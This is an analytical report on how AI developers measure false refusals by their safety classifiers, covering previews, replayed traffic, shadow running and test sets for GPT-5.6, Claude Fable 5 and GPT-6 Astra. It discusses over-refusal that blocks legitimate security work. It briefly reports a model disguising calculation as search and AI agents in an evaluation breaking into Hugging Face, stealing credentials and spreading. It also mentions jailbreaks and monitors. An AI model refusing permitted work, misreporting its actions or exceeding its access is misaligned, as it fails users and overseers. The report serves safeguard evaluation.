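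The institute's tests also gave OpenAI more reason for caution about Sol's abilities. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, although the network was simpler than a real one. In June, the safeguards section described the models as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In July, OpenAI narrowed the claim to say they were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out reliable, autonomous attacks on well-protected targets. The edit may not mean much, since the introduction kept the older claim, but the new wording fits the institute's results better.

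The safeguards probably got tighter against known attacks between June and July. It is much less clear whether they got better or worse for legitimate users. In the release card, OpenAI says it "will continue reducing the impact" on these users, which is a promise about future work. The launch would have been a natural time to report a large improvement if the preview had already brought one.

OpenAI could have listened to its partners and still tightened the safeguards for the public release. During the preview, it knew every organisation using the model and could call them if something looked odd. After 9 July, its users included millions of people it didn't know, some of them attackers, so a setting that was too strict for 20 trusted partners might be reasonable for the public.

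### What came from partners and what came from attackers

The release card credits several changes to red-teaming, but its safeguards section credits none to preview partners. The partners may well have influenced OpenAI's policy wording or thresholds, though nobody outside the company can trace a specific change to them.

Red-teaming began more than three weeks before the preview and overlapped with it, which makes it harder to separate the two groups' effects. If OpenAI rewrote a rule to catch a jailbreak, the change might also have clarified the rule for defenders, or it might have blocked more of them.

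Red-teamers were also better placed to get problems fixed. They could see which classifier had let an attack through and read the safety reasoner's explanation for its decision, so they could tell OpenAI roughly what had gone wrong. A partner who ran into a mistaken block normally saw only a short notice. OpenAI could have given a few trusted partners the same view of the safeguards and asked them to study false refusals. A leak would help attackers, but OpenAI had already accepted that risk with its testers.

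Some partners may also have had little to report, if they mostly used the versions with relaxed safeguards that *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described.

To show what partners' feedback achieved, OpenAI would need to publish how many mistaken blocks they reported, how many its reviewers confirmed, which layers caused them and what it changed in response. It would also need to compare how the June and July safeguards handle the same legitimate requests. Neither card's safeguards section includes any of this. Anthropic has at least claimed a percentage reduction for its August retuning of Fable 5.

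### Adjustments after the release

By the end of July, OpenAI had removed from its help article the warning that repeated flags could trigger checks on every request from an account. OpenAI may have relaxed those checks, which would have helped security professionals, or it may have only rewritten the article.

On 6 August, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while its Codex and ChatGPT Work products kept the July versions. According to OpenAI, the new versions had the same set of safeguards described in the release card. Those safeguards can still make different mistakes on a new version, because activation classifiers depend on patterns inside the particular model. Feedback about the July version of Sol may therefore not fully apply to the August version.

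The Daybreak tiers followed four days later and mostly helped people willing to go through vetting. OpenAI requires identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations, and from 1 September it required individual members to use hardware security keys. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and misalignment. It also encouraged Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that reviews actions needing higher permissions before they run. For these users, some of the checking moved from what the model writes to what it does, where it is easier to see which system an agent is about to act on.

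OpenAI reused the GPT-5.6 safeguards in GPT-6 Astra and was still calibrating its cybersecurity checks when GPT-6 Cyber appeared in November. OpenAI may have applied some of what it learned from GPT-5.6 to these later systems, but it hasn't published a comparison that would let outsiders check.

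## Testing safeguards on recorded traffic, test sets and weaker models

A developer can find many false refusals without giving the new model to anyone outside the company. It can replay what people asked its older models, run a new classifier silently on current traffic, or put together test requests. It can also try the safeguards on a weaker model first. Each of these methods lacks something a preview provides, either real use of the new model or users who experience the blocks.

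| Method | Source of the requests | Model that answers | Do users experience the blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Recorded chats with an older model | The new model | No |
| Shadow running | Live traffic | An existing model | No |
| Test set | Requests the developer writes or selects | The new model | No |
| Weaker model first | Live traffic | A weaker model | Yes |
| Staged preview | Live traffic from selected users | The new model | Yes |

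### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI calls its replay method deployment simulation. It picks a random user message from a real conversation and removes everything after it. The new model writes the next answer, and a grading model checks it for unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that show such behaviour is the forecast for how often it will occur once the model is released. OpenAI can then check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

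For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5 and had Sol rewrite the final answer. It sampled uniformly from the conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding any with images or other media. It didn't simulate Terra or Luna. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

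OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2-fold for this simulation. With that error, a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers might appear 12 times in the simulation, or about 8. But OpenAI calculated the figure by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what the model had originally done. The figure therefore measures how faithfully the replay reproduces a model already in use, not whether the forecast for Sol came true.

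The evidence about real forecasts comes from earlier models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold for the predicted rates.

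The results for GPT-5.4 were more mixed, and overall the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers can reduce. Still, a developer that relied on such a forecast for false refusals could find a very different rate at launch.

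### Adapting replays to false refusals

OpenAI used these replays to forecast disallowed output. The paper tracks 20 behaviours, none of which is a false refusal. The closest is asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The forecasts for Sol also cover only what the model writes before the outer safeguards act on it.

A developer could adapt the method to test safeguards fairly easily, since OpenAI says the method could simulate any property of a deployed model. The developer would run the replayed conversations through the full set of safeguards, record every pause and block, and have reviewers compare the blocked requests with the written policy. The reviewers could also read what the user did next in the original conversation, which the replay hides from the new model. If an engineer asked for a program that triggers a bug and later pasted in her patch for review, her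 request was probably honest.

False refusals are common enough to measure by replaying recorded traffic. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a false-positive rate of 0.05% is 100 times higher than that. But false refusals are concentrated in a few subjects. Suppose a developer replays 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are legitimate security work, and the safeguards wrongly block 20 of those. The estimated rate for security work is 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Replaying extra security conversations would narrow the range, but the developer would have to correct for them when calculating an overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest the same kind of correction for rare failures.

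Replays also work well for comparing two versions of the safeguards, because both can process the same requests. OpenAI could have used replays to show whether its July safeguards for GPT-5.6 blocked less legitimate work than the June ones.

### What replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI's disallowed-content forecast for Sol used only ChatGPT conversations, so it didn't cover the API or Codex, the only places the GPT-5.6 preview ran. The research paper's main experiments also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers and conversations with file attachments. A sample like this wouldn't include an engineer who uploads her company's code or works on it in Codex.

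Long agent tasks are harder to replay because the agent edits files and runs commands, and letting an unreleased model do that on live systems could cause damage. OpenAI instead has a second model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code as it was at the time. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own employees, a judging model tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Sol, the rate was 42%. This is good evidence that a developer can replay agent work realistically, but OpenAI's employees may rarely do the security testing or laboratory work that triggers the safeguards.

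Tests with simulated tools also reveal little about delays. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes similar tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, where the team used simulated versions of tools that change data. The tests caught failed tool calls before customers saw them, but didn't cover response times or side effects. A developer replaying conversations could time its safety reasoner, but it wouldn't learn how long the queue gets on a busy afternoon or whether an agent's other connections expire during a pause.

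The biggest gap in recorded traffic is new kinds of task, because people mostly ask a model for things they think it can do. If GPT-5.5 was poor at searching a large codebase for flaws, its users probably stopped asking it to, and users whose security requests it refused may have given up too. Recorded conversations therefore contain too few of the requests that a stronger model will attract and that its safeguards are most likely to block.

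Williams and colleagues found that changes in what users asked were a smaller problem than flaws in the replay system. With a perfect replay system, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is reassuring for routine upgrades, but they caution that it doesn't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. OpenAI gave the jump in GPT-5.6's abilities as one reason for releasing it in phases.

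Even for familiar tasks, a replay ends after one answer, so it doesn't show whether a user would reword the request, retry it on Luna or give up. OpenAI also removes the identifiers that link conversations to accounts, so it can't reproduce the extra checks a user might face because of earlier flags.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new classifier scores live traffic on an existing model but cannot block anything. Users get their normal answers, and the developer counts how many the classifier would have stopped.

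A developer can learn a lot about a safeguard from its own traffic, as Anthropic's work on classifiers shows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model generated it. The prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

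The team could tell without a preview that this was far too strict. They added more permitted content to the list, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more. With these changes, classifiers for the same threats refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The sample was recorded traffic, so this wasn't strictly shadow running. It was also small, and the increase amounts to only 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so chemists would have been refused more often than the average suggests.

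Anthropic ran the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in shadow on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A detector that needs little compute checked the model's activations in every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores to make its decision. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. For every million queries, that means about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals, and people could read all 500.

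The paper compares this system with three earlier designs. The "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with its prompt, and the two-stage version first runs a classifier that needs less compute.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
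| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In Cunningham and colleagues' table, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the last-generation system, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. They highlight a larger fall, from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that figure comes from a sample of conversations and the 0.05% from individual queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version. Its main advantages are that it needs much less computation and is harder to break. If the last-generation system added the 23.7% to computation that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add less than 1%.

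The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so wrong refusals were at most 0.05% of that month's traffic. But this is again an average over all subjects, and the paper mentions that the activation detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. These classifiers were also built to stop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier for cybersecurity, where ordinary work looks much more like misuse, could have a far higher rate of wrong refusals.

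Shadow running covers many people whom a developer would not think to invite to a preview. But they still get their answers, so they have no reason to complain, and the developer has to judge each flag from the text alone. The results also come only from the existing model. A stronger model might respond to the same prompt with a more complete exploit, which could trigger a classifier that had not flagged the weaker answer. Similarly, an activation detector's results on Sonnet 4.5 may not hold for the next model.

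### Test sets of harmless requests

To build a test set for false refusals, a developer can start with a forbidden request and write harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. A question about making ricin might become one about how hospitals treat ricin poisoning. Experts confirm that the policy allows each request, and the developer counts how many the model or its safeguards refuse. The developer can also pick suitable requests from real traffic.

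Sharma and colleagues used such tests to set their classifiers' thresholds. The tests included OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and WildChat, a public set of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team tried many combinations of thresholds and kept those that raised refusals by no more than 5 percentage points on OR-Bench and met similar limits on WildChat, then chose the one that caught the most attacks. To check chemistry in particular, they used harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat and added exam questions.

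The limit of 5 points is less lenient than it may sound because OR-Bench consists entirely of requests that are likely to trigger refusals. On Claude.ai, the classifiers chosen this way raised refusals by only 0.38 points. A test like this is useful for comparing safeguards, but not for estimating how many users will be blocked.

OpenAI's biology test draws on invented prompts, red-teaming and real traffic. On the harmless prompts, a score of 1 would mean no false refusals. With no safeguards running outside the model, scores fell from 0.848 for GPT-5.2 to 0.696 for GPT-5.4, then rose to 0.917 for GPT-5.5 and 0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the test for every model can catch a drop like the one at GPT-5.4 before release.

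Sol's score of 0.989 leaves little room for improvement, so the same test may not be much help with later models. It may also be imprecise. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but in a set of 90, that score would mean a single refusal.

Some evidence also suggests that hand-picked prompts poorly predict what happens after release. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed substantially, the tests predicted the direction correctly in 7 and the simulation in 12. Tests for false refusals may do better, but they can share this weakness if the developer mostly picks prompts that older models refused.

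Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. The tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehaviour rather than false refusals, so the result is only a reason for caution.

### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model first

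Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. MeriTalk reported that the company said it expected to introduce some of the missing safeguards with a future, less risky Opus model. It released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company would use the release to test guardrails against cyberattacks.

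Opus 4.7 came with safeguards that automatically block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills during training. It said that lessons from real use would help it work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos. According to ITPro, security professionals who wanted to use the model for legitimate work such as penetration testing could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.

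Testing safeguards on a weaker model exposes a large, varied group of people to real blocks, and it quickly produced the April complaints about Claude Code. An English-language test set would miss the reported refusals of Russian prompts, and replaying recorded traffic without account details couldn't reveal a failure to recognise approved exemptions. Fixes for such problems should carry over to a stronger model, because they depend more on the policy and the account system than on the model.

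Thresholds set on a weaker model are less likely to carry over to a Mythos-class model. People with difficult security problems have little reason to bring them to a model with deliberately weakened cyber skills, so the safeguards are tested on fewer of the tasks that a Mythos-class model would attract. Exemptions also remove many of the professionals who do the most dual-use work from the trial.

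The trial didn't solve the problem quickly. In June, Anthropic still considered its safeguards too weak for general access to Mythos-class models. The verification programme most clearly carried over, because it took in the Mythos Preview organisations in October. This suggests that Anthropic found a workable way to give vetted professionals access, but it doesn't show that the classifiers had become better at recognising legitimate work.

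Testing safeguards on a weaker model may also be unfair to its users. Opus 4.7's users had legitimate requests blocked partly so that Anthropic could prepare for a stronger model that most of them couldn't use. Because Opus 4.7 was less dangerous, blocking its answers also prevented less harm. A preview avoids some of this unfairness because its users have agreed to try something unfinished, but they are less representative of the model's eventual users.

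## What a preview can and cannot show

A staged preview is best at finding common problems. If a fault affects one organisation in five, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 participants will run into it. If it affects one in 100, the chance is only 18%.

A preview also shows how a delay affects a customer's tools. Suppose the safeguards pause an agent's answer for 90 seconds, and the customer's build system, which compiles and tests new code, stops any step that takes longer than 60 seconds. The AI developer's log records a short wait followed by a permitted answer, while the customer sees a failed build. A simulation would probably miss this failure because its designers wouldn't think to copy that customer's time limit.

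Participants can also report tasks they couldn't finish. A security analyst might ask ten questions about a suspicious program and get nine good answers and one refusal. If the model refused to decode the program's hidden instructions, she has to start again with another tool despite the 90% success rate. During the GPT-5.6 preview, participants sent product feedback to their account representative, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. A representative can ask what the customer was trying to do, although customers may not report small annoyances.

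Finally, real users bring work that nobody thought to test. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the preview that no evaluation can represent every real-world workflow. *Guardian false positive crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) counts at least ten substantive public complaints from Codex users about false alarms, filed between April and July. They involved routine system administration, internal documentation, and government work on GSM, a standard for mobile phone networks. Someone writing harmless test prompts for a cybersecurity classifier would probably start with malware and exploits, and might never cover phone networks.

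### Unrepresentative users

Preview participants do a different mix of work from the public, which can change the measured error rate even if the safeguards are identical. For example, if the safeguards wrongly blocked 5% of security requests and 0.1% of all others, the error rate would be higher in a preview with a larger share of security requests.

| | Security work | Other work | Overall rate of wrong blocks |
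|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 30% of requests | 70% of requests | 1.57% |
| Public | 1% of requests | 99% of requests | 0.15% |

The preview's rate of 1.57% is about ten times the public rate, and a developer who mistook it for the public rate might loosen the safeguards much more than necessary. A preview with no security work would understate the rate at 0.1%, which looks reassuringly close to the public rate but leaves out a third of the wrong blocks.

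The developer can correct for this by measuring each group separately and weighting each result by that group's share of public use. In the example, 1% of 5% plus 99% of 0.1% gives the right answer, 0.15%.

But reweighting only helps with groups that took part. Suppose biology makes up another 0.5% of public requests, and the safeguards wrongly block 10% of them. The public rate of wrong blocks is then about 0.2%, and a quarter of those blocks affect biologists. If no biologist was in the preview, the developer has no biology rate to weight and will still estimate 0.15%.

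The GPT-5.6 preview left out several groups by design. OpenAI invited only organisations that already had an account representative, and there was no waiting list. Individuals weren't eligible, and membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for vetted security professionals, didn't qualify anyone. Freelance researchers and students who do security work therefore had no way to apply.

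Even within one group of users, the error rate measured in a preview may not hold after general release. A large company's security team usually sends its questions with a codebase and a description of the task, while a student may type a single question without context, which looks more suspicious. Preview participants with an account representative can also call someone about a wrong block, so each one disrupts their work less than it would for a member of the public.

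The best remedy is to choose participants by the work they do and include some people with no existing relationship with the developer. Letting a neutral third party choose the early users, as researchers proposed in 2021, would also help. After the preview, the developer can release the model to a small random share of ordinary accounts and check whether its reweighted estimate was right.

### Few users, and fewer organisations

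Suppose participants send 3,000 independent, legitimate requests and the safeguards block none of them. The true rate of wrong blocks could still be 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that all 3,000 requests get through is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, which makes 0.1% the 95% upper bound. So even after a preview with no errors, a service that handles ten million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block 10,000 of them daily.

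The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but requests from one organisation resemble each other. Its employees work on the same code, use the same vocabulary and may share an account whose earlier flags affect later checks. The usual correction is to divide the number of requests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of requests per organisation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two requests from the same organisation. If one wrong block doesn't make another at the same organisation any more likely, ρ is 0. If the safeguards always block either all of an organisation's requests or none of them, ρ is 1.

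If 20 organisations each send 5,000 requests, the preview collects 100,000. Even a correlation of 0.01 between requests from the same organisation divides the effective sample size by about 51, so the 100,000 requests carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

| Organisations | Total requests | Equivalent number of independent requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100,000 | about 1,960 |
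| 20 | 1,000,000 | about 2,000 |
| 200 | 100,000 | about 16,700 |

Admitting ten times as many organisations yields much more information than collecting ten times as many requests from the same ones, which adds almost none. On these assumptions, a preview with as many partners as GPT-5.5 had would be more than eight times as informative as one with the 20 or so that tried GPT-5.6. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.01, and OpenAI hasn't published how many requests preview participants sent.

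Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, a developer needs about 23,500 independent requests before the fix and another 23,500 after it. It needs far fewer if it saves the original requests and runs them through both versions, because differences between users then cancel out.

A developer with only a few partners should therefore use the preview mainly to find out what goes wrong and why. It can get a better estimate of the overall rate by running the safeguards silently on ordinary traffic. If it measures a rate in the preview, it should publish a range with it.

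### Absent attackers

A preview provides poor evidence about misuse because its participants have little reason to attempt it. They have agreements with the developer, which knows who they are. We would therefore expect to see no misuse whether the safeguards were strong or very weak.

The absence of attackers also distorts the feedback on false refusals. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of requests were prohibited, 14% of blocks were correct. In a preview with no prohibited requests, every block is wrong. A developer that tuned its safeguards only on this feedback would have reason to loosen them after each complaint but never to tighten them.

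The remedy is to have people attack the model and to check every loosening of the safeguards against their attacks. OpenAI did some of this during the GPT-5.6 preview. Its release announcement, reproduced in Tabbit's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 release notes and benchmark results*, describes working with expert organisations and trusted partners to stress-test the defences. The UK AI Security Institute still found weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards through dedicated testing.

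Dedicated tests can also reveal differences that honest partners could miss in months of normal work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that on its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Red-teamers can't show how many attackers will turn up after release, what they will want, or which stolen accounts they will use. A developer has to learn that from public traffic, so it needs to keep testing and monitoring after the preview. OpenAI has a rapid-response team for this and arranged for outside assessment of GPT-5.6 to continue after release.

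### Short previews, missing products and later changes

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, including the Fourth of July holiday and about eight American working days. OpenAI warned that it might switch on access gradually, so some participants may have had less time. The preview was long enough to cover everyday tasks, but a security test that a company runs once a quarter had only about a one in seven chance of falling within it.

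People also need time to change how they work. An engineer may start by giving a new model small jobs she can check easily, and let it work overnight only once she trusts it. Interruptions do the most damage during long tasks, so a short preview may end before she encounters the worst of them.

A longer preview would cover more of the important tasks that participants do only occasionally, but it would cost the developer sales and delay everyone else's access to the model. The developer could instead ask participants to repeat some of those tasks during the preview, such as last quarter's security test.

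A preview can also leave out some products, as OpenAI's left out ChatGPT. Approval for either the API or Codex didn't automatically include the other. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the cybersecurity safeguards in the API also differ from those in Codex, so a low error rate in Codex is only weak evidence about the error rate in an app that a customer builds on the API.

The obvious remedy is to include every product in the preview. If that isn't possible, the developer can treat a product's first weeks with the model as another preview, and assign people to read the complaints and record the delays.

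Even a perfect measurement goes out of date when the developer changes the safeguards, as OpenAI did between the GPT-5.6 preview and the wide release. Small edits can have unexpected effects when a safeguard is a model following written instructions. Vaughan argues that updating such instructions shifts the boundary between allowed and blocked requests unpredictably, and that no regression tests can guarantee that each update is an improvement. (Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work.)

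Regression tests would not provide a guarantee, but they would catch many mistakes. With preview participants' permission, a developer could save their legitimate requests, including the ones it wrongly blocked, and rerun them after every change. OpenAI already does this with known jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5 after its launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Partners such as Microsoft and Amazon had been testing Claude Mythos Preview since April, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. They started without the public safeguards, so their experience provided little evidence of how Fable's safeguards would affect ordinary users.

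At launch, Fable fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected some of these fallbacks to be mistakes. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company was working on improvements after launch because it wanted to make the model accessible as soon as it could (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

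A preview under the public safeguards would almost certainly have caught these mistakes. But Anthropic already knew that it was blocking nearly all biology, so a preview would have been more useful for showing how the blocks affected users. For example, Anthropic could have found out whether biologists could finish their work with Opus or stopped using Fable.

The angriest complaints were about Fable's hidden limits on AI-development work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If AI-development work made up 0.1% of all requests, the limits would affect 30% of that work.

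Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would also hurt people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Goldman doesn't report any test of whether the limits had this effect.

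By the next day, Anthropic had apologised, said it "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised the same visible fallback that it used for cybersecurity and biology. Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

Preview users probably wouldn't have discovered the hidden safeguard, which would have weakened only about 30 of every 100,000 typical answers. The critics learned about it from the system card. Anthropic could have learned of their objections before launch by showing the relevant paragraph to a few AI researchers, without giving anyone the model.

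Anthropic could have used a preview to measure the hidden safeguard's error rate by reviewing the flagged requests itself. But the result would have been out of date within days, because Anthropic had to change the safeguard to make it visible.

Fable's suspension later in June was a separate problem. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the Trump administration imposed the export controls that led to the suspension after hearing of a jailbreak in Fable's cybersecurity guardrails. Officials worried that the safeguards let too much through, so users who lost access in the suspension hadn't encountered a false positive. A preview with vetted partners would probably not have found the jailbreak.

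Anthropic seems to have reduced the friction in a later model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 over cybersecurity risks less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so it may have felt safe using looser settings. The drop in fallbacks therefore may not mean that the classifiers got better at recognising legitimate work.

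### GPT-5.6 after its preview

GPT-5.6 is a more direct test, because OpenAI ran a preview with safeguards active for at least some participants. Vaughan published his list of complaints on 18 July, nine days after the wide release. One user had reported that GPT-5.6's classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for blue-team work (defending an organisation against attacks). Another complained of flags on authorised defensive work in a local code repository.

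A preview that included Codex should have been able to catch this kind of failure. Perhaps participants reported it and OpenAI decided the remaining friction was acceptable. The security teams in the preview may also have been using the versions with relaxed safeguards, or none of them may have worked in the Codex app.

OpenAI hasn't published enough about the participants or their reports to settle this. The complaints are also limited evidence, because some of the ten predate GPT-5.6 and a public list of complaints can't show how many defenders used Codex without trouble.

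### Hugging Face's incident response

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into refusals in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. Agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned out to be responsible.

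To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

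Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His business is built around open models, so he has an interest in this argument. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Hugging Face was more careful in its own account, writing that the experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models and that it was sharing its feedback with the providers.

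OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack if they had been in place. But the safeguards that Hugging Face encountered stopped only the defenders.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked its requests, so we can't tell whether any of them had gone through a preview. The blocks may not have been false refusals in the strict sense. OpenAI lists malware analysis among the tasks for which it gives vetted defenders more precise safeguards, and another provider might have required Hugging Face to apply for similar access.

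A preview would probably have caught this failure if an incident-response team had used the model with the public safeguards in place. Such teams regularly work with real attack data, so they would have run into the blocks quickly. Without such a team, the developer would have had to rely on a participant happening to suffer a serious break-in at the time. If each of 20 organisations suffers one every five years, the chance that at least one of them does so during a 13-day preview is about 13%. The victim would also have to be willing to use an unfinished model in an emergency.

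A developer could test this without waiting for a real emergency by giving participants the log of an old attack and asking them to reconstruct what happened within a few hours. The exercise would show whether the safeguards block the data, how much time the checks add, and whether repeated flags lead to restrictions on the defenders' accounts.

Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is sensible, but if many companies do it, the developers of hosted models will see fewer investigations in their traffic. Their measured false-positive rates could then fall even if the safeguards still make the models unusable for incident response.

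### GPT-6 Astra's predicted friction

OpenAI had warned users to expect extra friction from Astra's safeguards, but when it released the model on 3 September, many complaints were about not having access. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the staggered rollout frustrated users. ZURB's *OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra then locked out paying users* reported that enterprise cybersecurity clients and influencers got the model first, while many paying subscribers had to wait. Sam Altman apologised for the "messy rollout", and the head of Codex offered a "banked reset", presumably of usage limits, for every day without access.

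This doesn't show that the predicted friction failed to appear. A model's safeguards can't interrupt the work of people who are still waiting for access, and the cybersecurity clients who got in early may have had looser settings. Users may also mistake a deliberate restriction for an error. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such restriction, the standard version's refusal to create proof-of-concept exploits.

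OpenAI has published one result relevant to interruptions to agents. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a similar share of each model's flags was mistaken, Astra should also cause fewer false alarms. But any pause by the misalignment monitor was a new kind of interruption for customers who switched from Sol. OpenAI hasn't published how many legitimate tasks the monitor has paused or stopped since the release.

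A preview with ordinary engineers would probably have revealed this friction. Suppose 50 engineers each ran ten overnight tasks under the public version of the monitor, and it wrongly stopped 5% of the tasks. OpenAI would then have about 25 stopped tasks to investigate, and the engineers could explain what each agent was supposed to do. Astra's alpha test was a poor substitute because it focused on advanced cybersecurity. A small preview could hardly have predicted the delays in getting access, because they arose when OpenAI tried to give the model to a much larger group.
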